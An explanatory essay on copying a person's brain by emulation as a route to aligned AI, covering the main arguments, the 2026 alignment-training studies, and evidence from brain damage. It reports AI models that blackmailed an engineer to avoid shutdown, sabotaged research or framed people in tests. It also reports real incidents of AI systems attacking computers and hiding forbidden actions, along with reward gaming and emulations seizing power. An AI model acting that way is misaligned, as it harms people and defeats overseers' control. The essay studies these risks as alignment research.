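# Copying a person's values by brain emulation as a route to aligned AI

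## Whole brain emulation and the problem of specifying values

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for modeling a particular person's brain on a computer, in enough detail that the model would think, learn and act as that person would. The running model is called an emulation (or an "upload" or "em"), and the person whose brain it copies is the source person. Nobody has made an emulation. Neuroscientists would like to use emulations for research, and some people hope to outlive their bodies as emulations. Since about 2010, a few philosophers and AI safety researchers have also suggested using emulation to align AI. If engineers copied a trustworthy person's brain, the resulting AI might share that person's values without anyone having to write them down.

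### The alignment problem

The alignment problem is how to get an AI system to pursue aims that people would want it to pursue. It becomes more serious as systems become more capable, and a system can do great harm without aiming to. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a very powerful AI that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence. He sees no reason to expect humans to survive such a system in the long run. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing in Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015), considered the alignment problem the most important issue in superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human.

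The natural remedy is to specify the AI's values, which means stating what it should care about in rules, a formula or a written document. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) gives the example of a programmer who tries to do this with happiness. The programmer needs a utility function, a formula that gives every possible world a score, in this case in proportion to the happiness it contains. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer must define it. Defining it through other human ideas, such as enjoyment or flourishing, isn't enough, because those ideas need definitions too. The definition must eventually be written in terms of arithmetic operations and the contents of memory, which a computer can process.

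Programmers could replace happiness with a goal that is easier to measure, but the machine may then take that goal literally. A sufficiently capable AI told to make people smile could paralyse their facial muscles. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, takes this example from Bostrom and adds that even a mundane goal has the same problem. An AI that must make as many paperclips as possible needs to know whether staples count, and whether clips that snap at a touch count. Programmers could settle some of these questions in advance, but never all of them. Training by reward doesn't remove the difficulty either, because a system rewarded whenever a camera shows a big pile of paperclips may learn to point the camera at photographs.

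The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought Bostrom's worry was overblown. *Superintelligence 20*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reproduces his argument that understanding ethics as people now do is one of the easier problems facing AI, and that any AI clever enough to manipulate people would need that understanding anyway. Davis proposed naming a set of admirable people, now dead, and instructing the AI not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Like brain emulation, his rule relies on particular people instead of a definition.

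Davis was right about understanding, since current language models discuss happiness and fairness fluently even though no programmer defined the words for them. His further claim, that an AI that understands morality should be easy to get to follow it, is weaker, because the skilled manipulator in his own argument knows what people consider moral and ignores it. A commenter on the same post separated three tasks: working out what we want, stating it formally, and making it the AI's actual motive. Plain English may now be enough for much of the second task, but it does not settle what to ask for or whether the AI will be motivated to do it.

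Copying a person is meant to give an AI that person's motives directly. This is called value inheritance. The AI has the person's values because it copies the mechanism that produces them in that person.

### From brain to running copy

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic method as scanning a particular brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware. If the model is faithful enough, it will behave essentially like the original brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes what each step would involve with the methods neuroscientists now use on animals.

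Researchers first record the living brain's activity with implanted electrodes, or with fluorescent indicators viewed through a microscope. They may also switch chosen neurons on or off to see how the others respond. These recordings later help tune and check the model.

The detailed scan takes place after death and destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and image them with an electron microscope. The images can show individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. Electron microscopy shows little about the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts, so that information has to come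 from other techniques.

Next, programmers turn the map into a model. They represent each neuron with a set of equations, which may be very simple or may track the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. They give each synapse a strength and, in more realistic models, a rule for how that strength changes with use. An emulation without such rules could not learn as its source person did. If the scan doesn't reveal a quantity, the programmers adjust its value until the model's activity matches the recordings.

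Finally, a computer runs the model, which needs a body, either simulated or robotic, and surroundings. Light, sound and the body's chemical signals, such as hormones, have to reach the model in a form it can use, and its activity has to produce speech or movement. Experts disagree about how fine the detail must be at each stage.

Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that engineers could do all this with little understanding of the brain as a whole. They would need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its state changes. If they are right, a team could reproduce the machinery behind someone's kindness without knowing where in the brain it lies or how it works. This is the appeal of emulation for people who have given up on defining kindness. But without that knowledge, the team could not confirm that the emulation was kind by inspecting its parts.

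The word "emulation" has a stricter sense than "simulation". Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system by its state *x*, a rule *f* that updates the state in the light of the inputs *I*, and a readout *g* that turns the state into outputs *O*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system, with its own state *X*, rule *F* and readout *G*, simulates the first if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so Sandberg and Bostrom accept a looser match for them. An emulation in this looser sense still does what the original would do, for the same internal reasons.

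### Projects that resemble emulation

Neuromorphic AI borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular person. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, describes its developers as studying the human brain and adopting certain key features of its architecture. *Whole brain emulation*, an overview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, likewise defines it as inspired by the human brain but not wholly based on it. Neuromorphic AI is easy to confuse with whole brain emulation because both draw on the same neuroscience, but a neuromorphic design can copy how the brain learns without reproducing compassion.

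A simulation of a generic human brain comes closer. Eth places it between neuromorphic AI and whole brain emulation, because it has the form of a human brain but does not copy any particular person's. Existing models already reach human size. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) presents a network of up to 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. The work used magnetic resonance images of individuals' brains, but these do not resolve single neurons, so they could not supply anyone's actual wiring at that level. Another simulator, *CerebroSim* (2026), aims at 100 trillion synapses, and its account of the field judges progress by how efficiently supercomputers run models of biological size. That efficiency is a real engineering achievement, but it has no bearing on whether a model resembles a given person.

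The phrase "digital twin" makes the distinction even less clear. In November 2026 the neuroscience news site The Transmitter reported, in *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Whether such a model counts as an emulation depends on whether it reproduces the internal workings of one person's brain, and a close fit to the data would not show that it does. A failed attempt at emulation can also produce something in between. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, which summarises Bostrom's chapter on the technology, notes that a lower-fidelity copy might be humanlike without being a copy of any specific human. That is a serious loss for alignment, because a generic brain has no source person whose past conduct anyone could examine.

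People today are most likely to confuse an emulation with a program that imitates someone's words. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a hypothetical language model trained on a person's diary. It could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. They attribute this to the diary holding far less information than the writer's brain, so that many different brains could have produced the same pages. The same reasoning applies to values, because a diary records only some of a person's choices and the program would have to guess the others.

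### Values and basic values

Chalmers uses "values" broadly, to cover goals, desires and preferences. In the alignment debate, an agent's values are what it cares about and aims at, including its moral commitments, and they show in what it would choose across many situations. A person who praises honesty but lies whenever lying benefits them does not value honesty much in this sense. Chalmers concedes that talk of an AI's values may be anthropomorphic, because a very advanced machine could be too different from humans for the word to apply, but this concern is weaker for a copy of a human brain.

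Chalmers then distinguishes basic values, which people hold for their own sake, from nonbasic values, which follow from the basic ones in particular circumstances. Nonbasic values can therefore change when the circumstances do. His example is self-preservation. Suppose engineers emulate a woman who values her own survival. The emulation values its own survival just as much, but because it is software, it may come to care more than she does about how the world treats emulations. The two would then disagree over a law on switching emulations off, even though the copying was perfect. Chalmers expects such differences to grow if designers make several emulations of one person or tweak an emulation's values after setting it up.

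He therefore claims only that an emulation is likely to share its source person's *basic* values. This distinction separates a bad copy from a good copy in a new position, provided that someone can say which of a person's values are basic. Petersen gives a reason to doubt that this is always possible. When Scrooge comes to prefer cheer to cash, one can say either that he changed what he fundamentally valued or that he had wanted happiness all along and found a better way to get it. Petersen sees no sharp line between working out one's final ends and finding the means to a vaguer, fixed end. If he is right, people watching an emulation drift away from its source person's opinions could honestly disagree about whether its basic values had changed.

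An emulation could have its source person's values without being conscious or being the same person, because values in this sense show in choices, and a copy could make the same choices either way. When Chalmers discusses the impact of AI, he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, and he treats personal identity as a separate matter.

### Where the proposal came from

People speculated about uploading minds long before anyone applied the idea to AI safety. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, made emulation a concrete engineering idea and listed the technologies it would need. Its introduction gives scientific, economic, personal and philosophical reasons to study the subject, but does not include safer AI among them.

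A small circle of people soon began to argue that emulation could help with alignment. An informal poll at a workshop of the 2009 Singularity Summit found that the vast majority of participants expected emulation to allow a safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Anna Salamon's conference abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports the poll, which recorded enthusiasts' untested beliefs. Chalmers spoke at the same summit, and his 2010 paper recommended "human-based AI first", if possible. In 2011 Salamon and Carl Shulman prepared a talk for AGI-11, a research conference, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), which released the video. Both had been on its staff when it was called the Singularity Institute. Salamon's talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform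 for creating safe AGI*, treated emulations as a stage on the way to other AI, which the emulations might help make safe.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom compared the dangers of brain emulation with those of other routes to superintelligence. Eth argued in a 2017 paper for achieving emulation before AI that programmers design from scratch. By 2025 the hope of easier alignment had reached the technical literature, where Zanichelli and colleagues list it among the reasons people pursue brain emulation, along with basic science and testing psychiatric treatments.

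## The argument for copying a person, premise by premise

The case for aligning an AI by copying a trustworthy person comes down to five premises:

1. Other ways of giving an AI good values are unreliable.
2. The brain realises a person's values, which is to say that people care about what they do because of the structure and activity of their brains.
3. A good enough copy of the brain therefore has the same values.
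4. Some person has values that others know to be good enough.
5. Those values persist as the copy gains speed, power and intelligence.

If all five premises are true, engineers could give an advanced AI good values by emulating the right person, and they would have no equally reliable alternative.

Unlike the other premises, the one about other methods concerns whether there is reason to choose emulation over the alternatives. If there were an easier way to build an AI with excellent values, an emulation might still have such values, but few people would see an alignment reason to cut up a volunteer's brain. Anyone who defends this premise has to compare emulation with the best alternative available, and the alternatives in 2026 differ from those in 2010.

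The premise that the brain realises a person's values would be false if those values belonged to an immaterial soul, which no scan could capture. It would also be false if a person's kindness depended heavily on things outside the brain, such as hormones, a familiar body or the company of friends. A team could simulate some of these if it knew which ones mattered.

If "good enough copy" means "accurate enough to have the same values", premise 3 is true by definition and gives engineers no target. A useful standard would be one the team could measure without already knowing the copy's values, such as scan resolution. But a copy might meet that standard, talk and remember like the source person, and still care about different things. Neuroscientists have not established how exact a copy must be to rule this out.

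Premise 4 claims that a suitable person exists and that other people can recognise them. It would be false if everyone had faults that become disastrous in someone with enough power, or if nobody could tell suitable people apart from those who behave well only when others are watching. Whoever chose the source person would rely largely on that person's past conduct, but nobody has lived at many times human speed or alongside copies of themselves.

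The last premise is that a successful copy would keep the person's values, or that people could notice and undo any change. Power might corrupt the emulation, centuries of subjective time might change what it cares about, or an attempt to make it more intelligent might accidentally damage its conscience. Testing the emulation, adjusting it and restarting it from a saved copy could also make up for some errors in the scan. This would help less if the team had copied only part of the person, because the copy might have the person's intelligence without their compassion. Eth expects safety to fall and then rise again as designs come closer to a particular human brain, so a close but imperfect copy could be less safe than a design that doesn't resemble that brain at all.

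### Chalmers, Bostrom and Eth

Chalmers defends a cautious version of the argument. His "human-based AI" includes biologically enhanced people as well as emulations. Such systems would probably inherit human faults along with their sources' basic values, since people want some things that on reflection they would prefer not to want. Chalmers answers that we at least understand these faults well. He doesn't look for an exceptional source person, because he wants a world that broadly conforms to human values, and a source with broadly human values would be enough for that. He also limits the argument to human self-interest, and accepts that someone might prefer on moral grounds to create a better species.

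Familiarity with human faults is an advantage, but people learned to manage those faults in other humans, whose power is limited. A greedy official grows old, needs colleagues and can lose an election. An emulation may face none of these limits, so knowing that it is greedy would not be enough to manage its greed.

Bostrom treats the copied person as one option among several. He lists four ways to give an AI acceptable motives:

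- Direct specification means stating the rules or goals outright, as in the attempt to define happiness.
- Domesticity means giving the AI modest aims and a narrow range of activity, such as answering questions, so that programmers need not capture everything people care about.
- Indirect normativity means describing a process for finding out what the AI should value, and leaving the AI to carry it out. The best-known proposal, Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", is that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.
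- Augmentation means starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent.

Augmentation requires a mind that already has good values, so programmers cannot use it for an AI built from scratch. An emulation or a living person with biological enhancements would be a natural starting point. The method depends entirely on which mind is chosen and how the enhancements change it. Bostrom included augmentation without endorsing building emulations first. As Eth reads him, he leaned towards AI designed from scratch, because people who began with emulations would still face a dangerous second transition to this more powerful kind of AI.

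Eth compares emulation with building an AI from the ground up. He argues that the builders of such an AI must both specify human values and learn how to align an AI with any chosen set of values, whereas a correctly built emulation would be generally safe even if nobody had done much work on either problem. He also expects mistakes to matter less with an emulation, because the brain tolerates small disturbances and psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about recognising antisocial tendencies. People would also have time to stop a dangerous emulation, he argues, because the brain's messy architecture would make it hard for the emulation to improve itself quickly.

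He adds that the first emulation is unlikely to take over the world, since seven billion minds of human intelligence already exist and none has done so. But none of those people can copy themselves onto new hardware or think a thousand times faster than their neighbours. These abilities make emulations useful, but would also make a bad one dangerous. Eth's own plan relies on emulations that think much faster than biological humans, and Salamon warns that a clan of copies of one person could take over by economic means or by hacking.

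### Superintelligence or trusted workers

Advocates of emulation make two claims that are easy to confuse. The strong claim is that the emulation, once augmented, would itself be the aligned superintelligence. The modest claim is that emulations would be trustworthy workers who could find out how to align other kinds of AI. Eth mostly argues for the modest claim. He wants intelligent and ethical people to work, as emulations, on AI built from scratch, and points out that if such a team failed, biological humans would be even less likely to succeed.

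The modest claim requires less of the source person, who must be a conscientious researcher among colleagues but need not be fit to run the world. It also requires less of the copying process, because the person's values have to survive a change of speed and surroundings but not a vast increase in intelligence. However, it needs the extra assumption that capable people can solve alignment if they have enough time to think. The problem of specifying values also remains, but it is left to the emulated researcher, who is better placed to solve it.

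Salamon's talk, which presents joint work with Shulman, contains the fullest case for the modest claim. She starts by observing that a world with emulations could not stay as it was. If human researchers can design artificial general intelligence, emulated researchers can design it faster. Emulation would therefore eventually lead to artificial general intelligence, unless research stopped permanently. Salamon thinks humanity would probably have a better chance of getting through the change if emulations came first.

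Her best-known reason concerns time. Developers in an arms race are tempted to give up safety for speed. Salamon imagines a project that is four years ahead of its nearest rival, which she gives as the American lead in building the atomic bomb. Suppose that this project produces the first emulations and has the hardware to run them at a thousand times human speed. Its researchers would then have

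4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 subjective years

in which to design safety measures before the rival caught up. At a hundred times human speed they would have 400.

These figures count only thinking time. A training run or a chemical reaction would take as long as it does now, and would seem a thousand times slower to the emulations. Living through four thousand years, about fifty human lifetimes, would also severely test whether a researcher's values persist. The project could instead run many copies for shorter periods, but each would then have to learn what the others had understood.

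The thousandfold speed is in doubt. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo by the LessWrong user djbinder, estimates that a detailed emulation on current hardware could run at no more than about five times human speed. The model has to update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the processors must finish one step before any begins the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds for each step, and the neuron calculations alone take about 11. At a hundred times human speed, they would have one microsecond, roughly the time a message needs to cross the network and return. Adding processors would not help, because the delay comes from communication between them.

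At five times human speed, Salamon's four-year lead becomes 20 subjective years, about half of one career. Djbinder estimates that running one emulation would cost around $40,000 an hour, or $8,000 for each hour of thought at the highest speed, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. Simpler models might be much cheaper and faster, but it is unclear whether they would stay faithful to the source person over months or years. Salamon made the speed conditional on hardware, so the estimate does not refute her reasoning, but it makes her example much less persuasive.

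Salamon's conference abstract gives another reason to want researchers who run on computers. When chips improve, biological researchers can run larger experiments but think no faster, so they are increasingly tempted to find a working design by brute force. Emulated researchers would speed up along with their experiments. They could do more thinking for each unit of computation, which favours understanding a design before building it. Many copies of fast emulations could also monitor later, less humanlike systems.

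To get trustworthy workers, Salamon relies on existing knowledge of human psychology. Before the technology arrived, people could work out how to select candidates and design institutions in which an emulation does best for itself by behaving well. In the talk she also imagines testing someone repeatedly from the same saved state, then placing copies in narrowly defined roles. She compares the result to a panopticon, a prison whose inmates can be watched at any time, and concedes that moral objections might prevent it. A tyrant could use the same methods to keep emulations obedient. Salamon also worries that competition between emulations could erode the values that made them attractive, and that edits to their brains could make them inhuman very quickly.

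Djbinder rejects both claims. A drug or a small genetic difference can alter someone's personality, and making a person far more intelligent is a much larger intervention, so an emulation looks like a poor starting point for superintelligence. As for the trusted workers, it is not obvious that people are more trustworthy than AI systems, or that even a perfect copy would stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. Djbinder also argues that developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model and will have put much more effort into designing and testing it. The strength of this argument depends on how well the testing has gone.

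### Safe, or safer than the alternative

The computer scientist Stuart Russell dismisses the idea in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on keeping AI under human control. He groups whole brain emulation with the simulated evolution of programs, as methods guaranteed to produce systems whose workings we don't understand. He thinks we would have roughly zero chance of controlling a superintelligent visitor from outer space, and about the same chance of controlling these systems. He declines to discuss such proposals further "because they are so obviously a bad idea". The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about a future society of emulations, quotes the passage in his 2020 review, *Russell’s Human Compatible*.

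Hanson replies that emulations are basically human minds in artificial brains and bodies, so anyone who rejects them for being opaque and hard to control would have to reject humans too. Society already lets people with opaque motives be born and hold power. A commenter on the review objected that society controls such people with police, prisons and the fear of death, and that nobody knows whether those would work on emulations. If one copy of a person commits a crime, it isn't clear whether a court should punish that copy or all of them. This is a good objection, especially for an emulation that has become superintelligent. A few emulated researchers working at modest speeds would be more like the humans in Hanson's comparison.

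Russell and Eth disagree less than they appear to. Russell wants machines that people can be sure of controlling, and emulation fails that standard. Eth argues that emulation is safer than AI built from the ground up, which could be true even if emulation is quite dangerous. A person who accepted both arguments would avoid building emulations if there were a safe option, but might still choose them if every alternative was worse.

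The argument therefore depends on the alternatives. Russell prefers an AI that continually infers what people want from their behavior rather than pursuing a fixed objective. Companies have instead built large language models, whose inner workings they only partly understand. Russell's complaint about opacity applies to these models as well as to emulations, so it is little help in choosing between them.

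### Learned values in 2026

The early advocates mainly compared emulation with goals that programmers write by hand. Eth mentioned in 2017 that an AI might learn values by observing humans and receiving their feedback, but this was then only a proposal. Developers now routinely do something like it. They train a language model to predict an enormous quantity of human writing, then train it further to shape how it behaves. Developers are again using written statements of values, now as part of this further training. *Claude's Constitution* describes in plain language the character and values that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and it plays a central role in their training. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it.

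*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this kind of training works. Anthropic had earlier reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, and that some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tried several ways of improving Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. Before the extra training, it misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three tests that gave it the chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

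The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations much like those in the tests. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, it fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it down to about 1%. The researchers then reached the same level with one twenty-eighth as much material, using examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice without facing any temptation itself. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct than models trained on near-copies of the tests.

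This is encouraging because training on one activity improved behaviour in another. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories were related to blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good responses. Good values can evidently spread, at least partly, beyond the examples used to teach them.

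The same researchers also found reasons for doubt. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI character in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Some of the good behaviour seems to belong to a character called Claude, and the model does not always treat itself as that character. The researchers caution that they tested a limited set of situations, and they consider the alignment of superintelligent AI unsolved.

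Other developers and research groups have had mixed results. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different statements of values, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models could still end up with different values. The same good conduct can evidently come from different motives, much as different people could have written the same diary. The experiment also suggests a way to influence which motives a model acquires. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a related method. In realistic conversations and tasks, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI behaved much like models trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The two companies used different models and documents, so their findings don't contradict each other, but together they suggest that the method is sensitive to details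 that nobody yet understands.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), from another Anthropic team, gave a less hopeful account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was referring partly to incidents outside the laboratory, in which Claude and other AI systems attacked the computers of real people and organisations and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey also reported that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch. This weakens djbinder's argument that developers can see into language models, though it does not show that they could see into an emulated brain any better.

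Premise 1 is no longer credible if it means that nobody can convey human values to a machine without copying a brain, because developers now do so in ordinary English. It is still true if it means that nobody can rely on a trained model to act on those values in unfamiliar situations. Lindsey's assessment is strong evidence for this second reading, because Anthropic has every reason to want the training to work. But even unreliable training methods now sometimes bring measured misbehaviour close to zero, so they work far better than the hopeless search for a definition of happiness.

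The standard for emulation has risen accordingly. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered whether he would rather entrust the future to what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection or to what a median human would want. He called it a close call and said he would probably pick Claude, though he remained very worried about the alignment of future models. This is one researcher's judgement of his own company's model, and a supporter of emulation would select someone much better than the median. Still, early advocates of emulation did not expect to lose such a comparison. Supporters now have to argue that a carefully chosen person's values would carry over to new circumstances better than a trained model's do. Researchers can measure the model's failures but cannot test an emulation, because none exists.

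## How exact a copy must be for its values to carry over

Until someone builds an emulation, the best evidence about premises 2 and 3 comes from people whose brains have changed. Illness, injury and drugs can disturb the processes that an imperfect emulation would get wrong, and doctors and relatives can then see whether the person still cares about the same things. The processes an emulation gets wrong depend partly on how finely its makers model the brain.

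### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail. At level 1, programmers ignore neurons and write modules for mental abilities, as in traditional AI. At level 2 they model regions of the brain and the connections between them, and at level 11 they model quantum interactions between molecules. The table lists the levels in between and the estimated operations per second needed to run a human brain in real time at each.

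| Level | What the model adds | What it still leaves out | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population network | Average activity of groups of neurons | Single neurons and the timing of their signals | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's firing and the changing state of its synapses | Ion channels and the effects of neuromodulators | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and modulation in small compartments of each cell | Concentrations of most chemicals | 10²² |
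| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | Proteins and gene activity | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene activity | How proteins join into complexes | 10²⁶ |
| 8. Protein complexes | The states of those complexes | Where in the cell they are | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Their positions and the cell's internal shape | The random behaviour of single molecules | 10³⁰ |
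| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of each molecule | Quantum effects | 10⁴³ |

Most of these estimates multiply the number of parts by the work per part and the number of steps per second. Level 5, for example, has 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing 1,000 operations per step at 10,000 steps a second, which makes 10²² operations a second. The figures date from 2008 and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But level 6 takes about ten million times as much computing as level 4, so engineers will want to stop at the coarsest level that works.

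Whether a coarse level can work depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A system has it when its large, slow behaviour doesn't depend on the details of its small, fast parts. Computers have it, because a program runs the same way whatever the individual electrons do. A turbulent fluid lacks it, so nobody can predict the large swirls without modelling the small ones. Nobody knows at what level, if any, the brain has it. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants thought emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two hoped coarser models would do, and two thought the first emulations might need some parts at level 8 or 9.

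Models include gene activity only from level 7 up. Neurons have to make new proteins to keep many memories for more than a few hours, so a model at the favoured levels would need a simpler rule to stand in for that process. The roadmap's test for emulating an individual might not reveal a bad rule. It requires that the model's activity resemble the source person's brain more than any other brain, and that the model keep most of the person's memories and skills. A woman made callous by illness would pass, because she still resembles her former self more than anyone else.

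A connectome also leaves out much of the brain's chemistry. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, change how whole groups of neurons respond. Scientists knew of more than 200 by 2008. Simulations suggest that dopamine from one synapse can affect cells 20 micrometres away that have no mapped connection to that synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom think modelling neuromodulation is probably crucial, since it affects mood and learning. They are less sure about glia, the brain's other cells, which nourish neurons and can excite or inhibit them. They rate the body's chemistry, including its hormones, as "somewhat likely" to matter. Even a crude simulated body would matter, because people deprived of sensation or movement begin to think and perceive less well within days.

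Many of the brain processes an emulation might leave out are slow. The tiny spines on which many synapses sit can change within hours or days, and a neuron's branches grow and retract over months. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that modellers could ignore the birth of new neurons if an emulation had to be faithful for only a few days. So the detail a copy needs depends on how long it will run. The essay *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* suggests that a copy with only the brain's fast electrical activity might be accurate for 30 seconds but not for ten minutes, because it could not learn or form new concepts.

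### Moral change after brain damage

The clearest neurological evidence concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the lower forehead that helps people use emotion in making decisions. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through this part of the brain of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman, and people who had known him found his character changed. *The neurobiology of moral sense*, a review, treats his case as the first demonstration that moral judgement requires particular brain systems. It also describes later patients with damage to this region who show little empathy for victims and don't mind when people break moral rules. Damage before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it.

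*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007) tested six patients with damage to this region on both sides of the brain. The researchers gave them hypothetical dilemmas, some of which asked whether they would personally kill one person to save several others. In one, a submarine has too little oxygen, and the captain can save the crew only by shooting a dying sailor. The patients approved of such killings unusually often. These answers are "utilitarian" in the sense that they accept harm to one person for the sake of a greater number. They aren't necessarily worse, and some philosophers would defend them, but if a copy gave such answers and the original person would not, the copy would have lost some of that person's values.

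Six patients is a very small sample, but *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists ten studies with similar results in patients with damage to this region, other frontal injuries or frontotemporal dementia. The change is also quite specific. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, these patients usually judge normally unless a dilemma involves personally causing someone serious bodily harm. They also tend to judge an act by its result and neglect the intention behind it, so they judge attempted and accidental harm abnormally.

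Damage elsewhere in the brain can have the opposite effect. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) studied five men whose memory had suffered after an autoimmune disease damaged the hippocampus, a structure that helps form memories and imagine scenes. The controls were eleven healthy men of similar age and intelligence. Everyone answered 50 questions, 13 of which posed a difficult choice like the one on the submarine. The patients approved of the harmful act in 33.8% of these cases, and the controls in 65.0%.

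The patients said they had followed their gut feelings and mostly had not pictured the hard dilemmas in extra detail. The controls had usually imagined the scene and weighed what would happen later. McCormick and colleagues suggest that the patients could not picture the consequences well enough to balance their horror at killing. If so, the patients may have cared about the same things as before and still chosen differently. Their hippocampi were on average only about 17% smaller than the controls' on the left and 12% smaller on the right.

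The size of these effects is uncertain. McCormick and colleagues report that the six patients in the 2007 study approved of 70.5% of the harmful acts, close to the 65.0% for the healthy controls in their own study, though comparing people across studies is risky. *The role of social cognition in decision making* raises a deeper problem, which is that a simple loss of emotion cannot explain both the patients' utilitarian judgments about imaginary killings and their non-utilitarian choices about real money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Patients with ventromedial damage rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, although accepting would have left both players better off.

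Some brain diseases weaken people's feeling for moral rules but leave them knowing the rules. Frontotemporal dementia damages the front and sides of the brain and often changes personality before memory. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a systematic review, includes a study that compared 26 people who had it with 26 who had Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. All three groups knew moral norms and could judge impersonal dilemmas, but the people with frontotemporal dementia did worse than both other groups at quick judgements that depend on emotion. A written ethics exam might therefore fail to detect the same fault in an emulation, because the emulation could know the moral rules but have a weaker feeling for them than the original person.

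Chemical changes can matter too. Parkinson's drugs that imitate dopamine lead some patients to gamble, shop or seek sex compulsively, and these urges often fade when the dose is lowered. Deep brain stimulation, which delivers current through implanted electrodes, has made some patients impulsive or manic. It has relieved compulsions in others, partly because they could then take less of the drug. Many compulsive gamblers hate what they are doing, so their conduct may have changed more than their values. *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues, 2012) found more utilitarian answers among 20 people dependent on alcohol than among 20 similar people who were not. This is weaker evidence, because the difference may have existed before the drinking.

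These cases strongly support premise 2. If people's values did not depend on their brains, a treatment for stiff muscles would be very unlikely to give someone a passion for slot machines. But they also make premise 3 harder to satisfy, because someone can lose part of their moral character and still talk, remember and reason well.

### Whether values need a closer copy than skills

Engineers would also find a fault in an emulation's skills more easily than a fault in its values. If the emulation adds badly, it gets wrong answers, and its makers can find the cause. But an emulation that cares a little less about strangers than the original person did may work just as well, so its makers would notice the change only if they had tested for kindness.

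A commenter on *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* suggests an anatomical reason why skills might be easier to copy than values. The commenter thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs much the same learning procedure everywhere, so a good model of one patch would help with all the others. Innate drives depend instead on a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness. Researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so at that rate the whole set would take centuries. The commenter therefore wants a map of the whole brain's wiring to find out which groups matter most for compassion. Neuroscientists disagree about how uniform the cortex is. But if the commenter is broadly right, a team that filled in missing details from general models could reproduce a person's intelligence long before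 their kindness.

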